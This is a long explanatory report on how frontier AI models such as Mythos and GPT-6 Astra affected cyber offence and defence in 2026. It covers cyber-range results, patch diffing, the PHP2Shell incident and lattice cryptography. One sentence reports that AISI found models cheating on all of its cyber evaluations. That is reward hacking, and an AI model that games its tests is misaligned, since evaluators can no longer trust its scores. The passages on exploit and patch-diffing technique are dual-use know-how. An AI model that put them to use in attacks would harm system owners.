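Epoch AI could not reach a similar conclusion about finding flaws, because no public benchmark of that skill was still hard enough to separate the best models. Recorded flaws at 21 large organisations rose sharply in April and May, but Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

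### What the sceptics' evidence refutes

curl, a free program and code library for moving data across the internet, is one of the most closely inspected pieces of software there is, and its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. According to Epoch AI, Mythos found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems of a more advanced kind than the earlier tools had. The startup AISLE also reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos.

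Both results count against the idea that Mythos finds flaws no other tool can. The curl result is stronger evidence because it came from a real search of real code by people with no reason to favour the model or its rivals. But curl is a single, unusual project, since few programs have had that much attention. AISLE's result is weaker evidence because recognising a flaw that somebody has already found is easier than searching a large program for it. A weak model may also flag a lot of sound code along with the faulty code. Curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both remarked on how few false alarms Mythos raised, which saves a great deal of time for the people who check each report.

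Neither result is about building exploits, where the evidence for a jump is strongest. If small, free models can already find serious flaws, then skilled flaw-finders were no longer scarce even before Mythos arrived. The main protection would have been the difficulty of writing exploits, which makes a large advance in exploit-building more worrying.

XBOW, a company that tests systems by attacking them, raised a more practical objection after having ten experts try out Mythos. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code. But it did worse on tasks that call for judgement, such as deciding whether a command is safe to run. It also depended on having a running system to probe, because many flaws come from how people configure and combine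 software. XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well or better for less money.

### From one exploit to a whole network

After using an exploit to get into one program, an attacker who wants to take over a company must still move from machine to machine, collecting passwords and permissions, which can take a skilled person days. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on this kind of work as well as on single skills. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

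AISI tests whole attacks on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where attacks can do no harm. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes a human expert about 20 hours. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. Mythos completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers on that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

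By May, AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. Meanwhile, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, a figure AISI later gave as 3 of 10.

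Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score this closely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so even the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. Models have now completed ranges that every earlier model failed, which is better evidence of progress than the exact success rates.

The ranges were also easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The attacker started inside, nobody was watching for intruders, the usual defensive tools were missing, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it was inside. In July, AISI added that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score does not always reflect the skill the test was meant to measure. Scores can also understate a model's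 skill, because AISI capped how much computing each attempt could use, and the models were still improving when they hit the cap.

### The models of late 2026

By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones. Then in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model it had rated Critical. OpenAI reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos had led four months earlier with full success on about half the flaws. A perfect score mostly means that the test can no longer measure improvement. Astra scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have seen discussions of the older flaws during training, which could explain part of the gap.

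*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests on current, off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular ran the tests in cooperation with OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table also gives results from Irregular's other tests, which cover longer attack scenarios and single skills.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
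|---|---|---|
| Real systems, "Easy" | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, "Medium" | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, "Hard" | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, "Elite" | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Single skills: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single skills: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single skills: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and they were not very accurate, since both models did better on "Hard" challenges than on "Medium" ones. The last row matters more. Astra was far better than Sol at attacking systems but hardly better at avoiding detection, a skill that cyber ranges without defenders do not test.

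While attempting the challenges, Astra found new zero-days. One, in a widely used database system, let it run its own code on the server. Another was in a common browser's JavaScript engine. The testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would have needed a further flaw to take over a normal browser. Irregular reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts had seen such attacks succeed before the company rated Astra Critical. The results may differ because of the targets or the time and money spent on each. Success against the best-protected software was still uncommon in September.

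### The Zero Energy test

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range, which simulated the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It had stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and, unlike them, no planted route for the attacker to find. A US security company, SpecterOps, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network had separate zones for offices, administration and research, and its machines ran protective software. The model began with no login details and had to gain administrator control of the research zone.

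AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, solved the Zero Energy cyber range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short one more. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

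GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in any earlier range. It matters for the scarcity of skilled attackers because only the best humans could devise new techniques for unfamiliar systems.

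The test was easier than AISI intended because a mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal machines without first breaking through the outer ones. AISI's report, quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore much stronger evidence about what a model can do inside a network than about whether it can get in.

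The test also lacked some protections. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that guards login secrets because it worked badly on simulated machines, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. No security team was watching, and there were no cloud services, which most real companies use. But AISI expects that the models would have done better with better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide, and it called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

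Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

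It no longer seems safe to assume that attacking a network takes a rare expert when its security is ordinary or poor and nobody is watching it. The assumption may still hold for the most hardened software and for networks that people are actively defending, but there is little public evidence because most tests have not included defenders.

### Who can use these abilities

AISI tested both Astra models with their safeguards switched off, a setting not available to the public. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests that used *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its rules, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A determined attacker can rephrase a request and try again, although OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky. So for most would-be attackers, experts are still scarce partly because companies limit access to the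 models that could replace them.

Open-weight models weaken that protection, because anyone can download them and their developers cannot monitor or withdraw them. They can also be much cheaper to use. According to The Decoder, one full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. In July AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that it could not tell from this measurement whether open models would repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5. Haigh nevertheless expects open models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, as Help Net Security reports, and has told organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

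## How long does a published fix protect people?

The shortage of expert attackers has also protected people who are slow to install updates, because few attackers could quickly turn a published fix into an exploit. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming visible to attackers and its installation on a given system.

### Why a patch reveals the flaw

A patch often changes only a few lines of a program, and anyone who has both versions can compare them. Suppose a server sets aside room for a 64-character username, and the new version adds a line that rejects longer ones. An attacker can infer from that line that the old version probably accepts a longer name and writes the extra characters over whatever is next to it in memory, and so knows what to send to any server still running the old version.

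This technique, *patch diffing*, is easiest with open-source software, where anyone can read the changed lines. With closed software such as Windows, an attacker has to compare compiled programs and work out roughly what the code does, which is slow work for a person.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how quickly flaws used to be exploited. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the fix for the flaw it used, and still hit many victims who had not installed it. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in equipment that companies use for remote access, took about two weeks. Of 25 flaws that the security company Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit. Patching within a few weeks was therefore a reasonable habit, but it did not guarantee protection, since the other nine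 flaws took less than a month.

### Anthropic's experiment with published patches

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how much a model could shorten this time. They began with 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla shipped in February and March 2026. For each patch, the models received the changed lines, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed Mozilla's test for the fix because it could have shown how to trigger the flaw. The models had no internet access.

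Each of six models had three attempts at every flaw. A model first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, which showed that it had found the flaw the patch fixed. It then had three attempts to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a secret from a file the engine normally cannot access.

The second set was 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models had no source code, only what an attacker would have on the day of the release: the compiled programs before and after the fix, Microsoft's public notes, and the output of standard tools for reconstructing and comparing code. They had to go from an ordinary user account on a test machine to full control of the machine, again with three attempts per flaw.

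| Result | Firefox engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Time to its first trigger | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Flaws it could fully exploit | 8 | 8 |
| Flaws that the next-best model could fully exploit | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and its eighth after about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in computing, or about $2,000 each. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the Firefox flaws in all 50 attempts it was given at each, while Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, did so for only one.

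These tests were easier than a real attack. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine on its own, so an attacker would still have had to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows flaws were all local, so they help only someone who already has an account on the machine, perhaps through a stolen password. The tests also left out finding victims, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. The reported times are the fastest of three attempts, although an attacker could get the same benefit by running several at once.

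Xiao and colleagues' results are more modest than their conclusion that one person can now turn a month's patches into exploits "in a single afternoon". Mythos failed to exploit more than half of the flaws in each set, and the Firefox exploits took it 12 hours. Access to Mythos was also restricted at the time, and the public models, tested with their safeguards off, did much worse. But the public models were improving quickly. Opus 4.5 could trigger two of the 18 Firefox flaws, and Opus 4.8 could trigger 11.

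### Counting the days of exposure

Mozilla publishes fixes in its public source code before it releases the version of Firefox that contains them. The fix behind Mythos's first exploit was public for 18 days before Firefox 148 came out. An attacker who started work when the fix appeared could have had a working exploit for the engine for almost all of that time, while users had no update to install. Mozilla has since moved its smaller updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If a fix can land on any day of the week, it waits three or four days on average, which is still several times longer than Mythos needed for all eight exploits.

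Microsoft releases most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Xiao and colleagues take Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers automatically, as an example of fast patching. Autopatch typically gets a fix to 90% of a company's machines in seven days and forces a restart on day 11. The table shows the time margin a company on that schedule would have had at each speed of attack.

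| Case | Time from fix to exploit or attack | Time to spare if patching ends on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | 59 days | 48 days |
| 16 of Mandiant's 25 flaws, 2020 | A month or more | About 19 days or more |
| Citrix Bleed, 2023 | About two weeks | About 3 days |
| Mythos Preview on Windows patches, 2026 | Hours | None, with up to about 11 days of exposure |

Many organisations take far longer than 11 days to apply a fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Fronter AI Models Like Mythos and GPT-Cyber Mean for Modern Cybersecurity* reports that they sometimes need months, even for critical fixes. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told the magazine that the time attackers need to exploit a flaw has fallen from months to less than 24 hours. Lee's figure describes the fast cases and can't be an average for all flaws, because attackers never use most of them.

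The number of fixes makes it harder to install them quickly. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in its October 2026 release, after nearly 1,000 in September, when the total was already about ten times the usual number. Attackers were known to be using only one of the October flaws before the release. By then, CISA had added 26 Microsoft flaws in 2026 to its catalogue of those known to have been exploited, while Microsoft had issued more than 4,000 fixes. An administrator who can't install everything could sensibly start with those 26.

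That approach works only while most flaws take too much effort to exploit. The catalogue lists a flaw after someone has used it, so it can't protect the first victims. Microsoft also publishes a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, but the Anthropic experiment casts doubt on it. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control of the machine through one rated unlikely.

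Katie Moussouris, who runs the vulnerability disclosure company Luta Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that "patch faster is not a viable solution for most organizations". She recommends reducing the number of systems that outsiders can reach, so that fewer fixes are urgent. Another approach is to block attacks while a fix is still being tested. In November, OpenAI and the network equipment maker Cisco released Shirudo, a free tool that lets AI agents write temporary protective rules for Linux systems without shutting the systems down, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool* (2026).

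### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The largest real test of the patch gap so far involved PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws that could let a stranger take over a web server without a password. The press soon called the flaws PHP2Shell.

PHP limits how much memory each visitor's request can use, and the first flaw involves requests that reach that limit. PHP then stops the request and cleans up. If it was halfway through writing a piece of internal data, the clean-up code may treat the unfinished data as complete. An attacker who makes a request run out of memory at that moment can use this to run their own code. The second flaw is similar. After a fatal error, PHP can keep pointing to memory it has already released, and a later request may then use whatever is there.

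PHP's developers had seen signs of the first flaw in 2024, after an outside security audit. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that pays for much of the work on the language, explained that nobody knew how to exploit the flaw and that every proposed fix risked breaking other software or creating new problems (quoted in Greig, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, 2026). It said the security team worked by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

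People using AI models found the missing attack soon after they started looking for it. The security company Calif began checking PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026, at the Foundation's request, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a way to run code on a server. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's own researchers reported the same flaw that day. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), a Japanese account based on the developers' statement, adds that the security company Wiz reported another route on 24 August and that OpenAI reported one more on 18 September.

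People disagree about how much of this the AI did. OpenAI's disclosure post, *Patch the Planet*, says that Calif identified a critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol. The security consultant Daniel Card told ITPro that a human had decided where to look, building on an earlier bug of the same kind. Both can be true, and the search may have succeeded because an expert supplied the hunch.

Better evidence of the model's contribution comes from Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made software packages. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, as saying that one of the original researchers told the company on Friday 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the same flaw by giving a frontier model the basic instruction "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". Knowing which program to search helped, but Chainguard had no further details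 until the next day.

### How the secret got out

The developers needed two months because the fix required large changes to the core of PHP. They planned to publish it on 22 October at 14:00 UTC. Until then the flaws were under *embargo*, meaning that everyone who knew about them had agreed to keep them secret. Companies that distribute PHP received the fix early so that their customers could install it as soon as the embargo ended.

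The table uses the hour-by-hour account in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) and an Amazon statement quoted in Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries an exploit on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread on forums and social media |
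| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces that it will release the fix a day early |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first proof of concept made by others |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix |
| 21 October, about 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

One of the first leaks was a forum post by a self-employed consultant with no connection to the companies involved. He later apologised and said a contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The post contained only reference numbers, a wrong severity score and a rough description. Calif's video did more damage because people copied it before the company took it down, and the Foundation believes it sped up attempts to reproduce the attack.

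Amazon doesn't know how the attacker on 17 October learned of the flaw. The attacker may have heard about it from someone under embargo or found it independently. Accounts also differ on whether a working exploit was public before the fix. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that one was, but the Foundation examined several that circulated that Tuesday evening and found none that worked.

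### Shutting down while waiting

For most of a day, website owners knew about a serious flaw that had no official fix. Britain's NCSC and the EU's computer emergency team advised organisations that couldn't patch to consider taking systems off the internet, and many did. Geo News' *Critical PHP flaw ‘PHP2Shell' triggers global website shutdowns as fix goes live* (2026) lists the Dutch government portal, the Dutch cybersecurity agency, the Port of Rotterdam, hospitals, Finnish government services, the Danish schools' communication platform and French local government sites. Dozens of British government services also went offline. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence agency, took down cyber.gov.au, the site that carried its advice on the flaw.

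Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said that the company saw thousands of attack attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. The count reached hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions that evening. Many of these attempts were presumably automated probes that would have failed against any server.

Recovery was quick for organisations with skilled staff. The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, ran versions of PHP too old for the official update. Its engineers isolated the flaw, had Claude write fixes for those versions, tested them with simulated attacks run by AI models on their own machines, and brought the site back online. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, described the recovery 21 hours after the site announced that it was down.

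Other owners had more trouble. Those with websites on shared servers had to wait for the hosting company. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that version numbers were an unreliable guide to whether a server was safe. The developers issued official releases only for PHP 8.2 and later. For versions 7.4 to 8.1 they published source code changes that owners or their suppliers had to compile themselves, and for older versions they published no fix. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations ran versions that were no longer supported. Cisco's security team, Talos, estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never be patched.

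Four weeks later, on 19 November, more than half of over 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched, according to data from the internet-scanning company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). The total is doubtful, since another scan in October found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. Scanners may also overstate the unpatched share by counting repaired old versions as vulnerable. Even if the true share is well below half, millions of servers probably had a patch gap of more than 29 days.

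### How much harm followed

*AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) called the flaw one of the most consequential security discoveries by AI to date. About three weeks later, some experts told ITPro that the threat had been overblown. Millions of attempts had led to only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. To take over a server through the flaw, an attacker must know the exact version and build of PHP it runs, so an attack demonstrated on one machine is hard to repeat on another.

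Worse cases came to light later. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports attacks on Check Point's security gateways, which guard the entrance to a company's network, going back to 30 October. That was nine days after the fix, so a company that patched on the 11-day schedule would have been too late for the first attacks. The attackers installed backdoors and tools for destroying virtual machines. Cybernews adds that hackers with suspected links to China used PHP2Shell to break into a network affiliated with the US government.

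The low number of victims could mean that the flaw was hard to use, that the shutdowns and firewall rules worked, or that most break-ins remain undiscovered. Probably all three played a part, but the available figures don't show how much each contributed. Attempts came within hours, as the Anthropic experiment would predict. Turning an exploit into a successful campaign still took days and worked mainly against poorly configured devices, which fits the experiment's main limitation. AI's role in the attacks is not well documented, unlike its role in finding the flaws.

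### Keeping a flaw secret when others can find it

Lorenc apologised for releasing Chainguard's fixed software early but defended the reasoning. 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*, a Bulgarian report that draws on Politico, says he believed attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws and thought the evidence was strong enough to justify breaking the embargo. Others involved disputed that. Lorenc conceded that it is unclear how much evidence is enough.

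Amazon's record of an attempt on 17 October gives Lorenc's view some support, but the Foundation's objection is still strong. For more than six hours, attackers could study the fix in Chainguard's compiled software while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. In Anthropic's experiment, Mythos triggered 18 of 21 Windows flaws within six hours without the source code, though it had Microsoft's public notes and debugging files. If attackers have comparable tools, an early release helps one company's customers but puts everyone else at greater risk.

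Firewall rules create the same difficulty. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* explains that when a large provider starts blocking a certain kind of request, anyone can send test requests and work out the rule from which ones fail. Fastly sells such protection itself, so its complaint about a competitor that acted early is partly commercial, but rules can be probed this way. However, a provider that waits leaves its customers open to anyone who already has the exploit.

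Seventy-one days passed between Calif's report and the release. Such a delay is safe only if no attacker finds the flaw in the meantime, and at least four teams found all or part of it during 2026. Some delay was still reasonable, because a hurried fix to the core of PHP could have broken many of the websites it was meant to protect, and the flaw did stay secret for about two months. Tom's Hardware therefore goes too far in calling the industry's customary 90-day disclosure period pointless. But every extra week now carries a greater chance that someone else will use a model to find the same flaw.

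The risk that an embargo leaks depends on how many people know, as well as how long it lasts. For example, if an embargo includes 100 organisations and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 20 organisations it is about 18%, but customers of the other 80 get the fix later.

Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a compromise proposed by OpenAI, in which more people are told about a flaw in stages. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and build a fix, using frontier models to look for ways around it. They then tell a few organisations that need time to prepare, then governments, then more distributors and hosting companies. Publication comes last, with help for those installing the fix. The maintainers make the final decision on who hears early, and each participant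 learns only what its job requires. The participants reconsider the publication date if the flaw leaks or attacks begin.

PHP's developers have already had to decide again which flaws justify an emergency release. Two days after the October release, they disclosed another flaw that required an unlikely combination of settings. They told users which setting to change and left the fix for the next regular release on 19 November. That release fixed 18 flaws, seven of them critical, although the developers said the critical ones also required unusual configurations. The security company Depthfirst had found one of them with frontier models.

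None of this protects a server that nobody updates. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to repair old versions that no longer receive fixes. It has also asked whether governments or companies that have lost administrative access to their own systems should use the flaw to get in and patch them.

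## Can encryption still be taken for granted?

PHP's developers could fix their flaw because it was a programming mistake. Encryption can also fail if the mathematical problem it depends on turns out to be easier than everyone thought, and no programmer can correct that.

### Keys and one-way problems

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right *key*, a long secret number, can read it. If a browser and a bank already share a key, they can scramble their messages with a cipher such as AES. But a new customer's browser shares no secret with the bank, and strangers may be listening. *Public-key cryptography* solves this problem. In the RSA system, the bank publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a private key that decrypts it. The bank can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

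The two keys must be mathematically related, so in principle anyone can calculate the private key from the public one. The system is safe only if that calculation takes too long. Designers therefore look for problems that are easy in one direction and extraordinarily hard in the other, as Gongora describes them in *Digital security*. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 takes a few seconds on paper. Finding those factors by dividing 3,233 by each prime in turn takes sixteen divisions. RSA-2048, which protects much of online banking, uses a product 617 digits long. Factoring it would take many trillions of years, according to Metz in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. Elliptic curve cryptography, the other common system, relies on a different problem: adding a point on a curve to itself many times is easy, but working out how many times someone did it is hard.

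Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Mathematicians have not even settled the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. A proof that some such problems are hard would not show that factoring is one of them. A proof that P equals NP would not necessarily break encryption either. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) points out that the damage would depend on how efficiently anyone could then solve the problems.

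Cryptographers believe these hardness assumptions because many capable people have tried to disprove them and failed. Researchers have published their partial successes, which show roughly how much margin is left. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that this took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. Breaking RSA-2048 would take tens of billions of times as much work, by the usual formula for the best published method.

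The one known exception requires a quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to calculate. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly, but nobody has built one that large. *Post-quantum cryptography* uses other problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

### Mistakes in code and breaks in the mathematics

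An encryption program can be insecure even if its mathematics is sound. Suppose a program should pick its primes at random, but a mistake makes it pick from a list of only 10,000. An attacker can try them all. The programmer can correct the mistake, and users can install the patch and make new keys. Attackers usually exploit mistakes like this rather than attack the mathematics, according to a comment in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*.

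The flaws that Mythos Preview had found in cryptography libraries by April 2026 were of this kind. Many programs share the code in these libraries, so one mistake can expose all of them. Cryptonewz (2026), citing Anthropic's technical blog, reports that the flaws involved TLS, which protects web connections; SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely; and AES-GCM, a way of using AES that also detects tampering.

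If the mathematics behind an encryption algorithm is broken, everyone using it has to switch to a different one, and attackers may be able to read messages they recorded years earlier. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

In July, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had begun to make progress on the mathematics of cryptography as well. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks, neither of which affects systems in use. One is on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The other is on a weakened form of AES, of the kind cryptographers practise on, which scrambles data in fewer rounds than the real cipher's ten or more.

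The expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic's estimates for the two larger versions fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², which still leaves their keys far out of reach. The model took about 60 hours, using several cooperating agents and some human involvement. Few people had relied on HAWK because it was still a candidate, and candidates are tested to find such weaknesses before people rely on them.

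### What lattice problems are

Two of the main post-quantum standards rely on lattices. A *lattice* is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper but in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the point nearest to a given spot is easy on graph paper, but in hundreds of dimensions no known method can do it in practical time if the grid is described in an unhelpful way.

A closely related problem, *learning with errors* (LWE), is easier to show. Suppose the secret is x = 2 and y = 3. Anyone can recover it from the equations 3x + 5y = 21 and 2x + 7y = 25 with school algebra. If the answers are changed slightly, to 22 and 24, the same algebra gives x ≈ 3.1 and y ≈ 2.5, which is wrong. An attacker can still guess two unknowns, but when there are hundreds, and only the remainders after division by a fixed number are public, the small errors make every known shortcut fail.

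In an *unstructured* lattice, the numbers multiplying the unknowns are random and independent, which makes keys long and calculations slow. ML-KEM, the standard for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, the standard for signatures, use a pattern to shorten keys and speed up calculations. If one row is 3, 5, 2, 7, the next is −7, 3, 5, 2, because each number moves along one place and the last returns to the front with its sign reversed. The length of such a row is the *degree*, which is 256 in both standards. The number of these patterned blocks side by side is the *rank*.

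The pattern may give attackers something to use, but the saving matters. Even with that saving, ML-KEM-768, the middle-sized version, needs 2,272 bytes of communication to set up a key, compared with 64 bytes for a modern elliptic curve method, according to *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025). Most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, and Signal and iMessage use it, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security company Trail of Bits.

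### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers with results that an unreleased Claude model had found. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time. It covers some small-rank versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, which are forms of learning with errors that have the pattern above. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on these problems. Ryan adds that the result could also matter for FN-DSA, another signature standard, which is based on a related problem.

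An attack's running time is *exponential* if adding one to the size n multiplies the work by a constant, as in 2ⁿ. Quasi-polynomial time grows far more slowly, for example as n raised to the power log₂ n. The table compares the two, ignoring all the other factors in a real attack. The last column multiplies the quasi-polynomial exponent by an invented penalty of 16.

| Size n | Exponential, 2ⁿ | Quasi-polynomial, n to the power log₂ n | The same with a 16-fold exponent |
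|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁴ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2¹⁴⁴ | 2²³⁰⁴ |

In the last column, the "faster" method is slower than the exponential one at sizes 256 and 1,024, and is faster only at 4,096. Anthropic's algorithm has a more extreme form of the same weakness, because it beats older attacks only on lattices much larger than anyone uses.

The other three papers support lattice cryptography. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, they show how a solution to one lattice problem would help solve another, and they refine estimates of how well existing attacks work. The first kind of result is reassuring because a cipher is easier to trust if breaking it would also solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. Anthropic said the three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.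 It also reported finding no better attack on them using a quantum computer, and no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using an ordinary computer.

A computer can check the proofs, so there is little reason to doubt the theorems. As Knodel notes, what the theorems mean for security is a separate question, and answering it took human judgement.

### Why cryptographers still trust the standards

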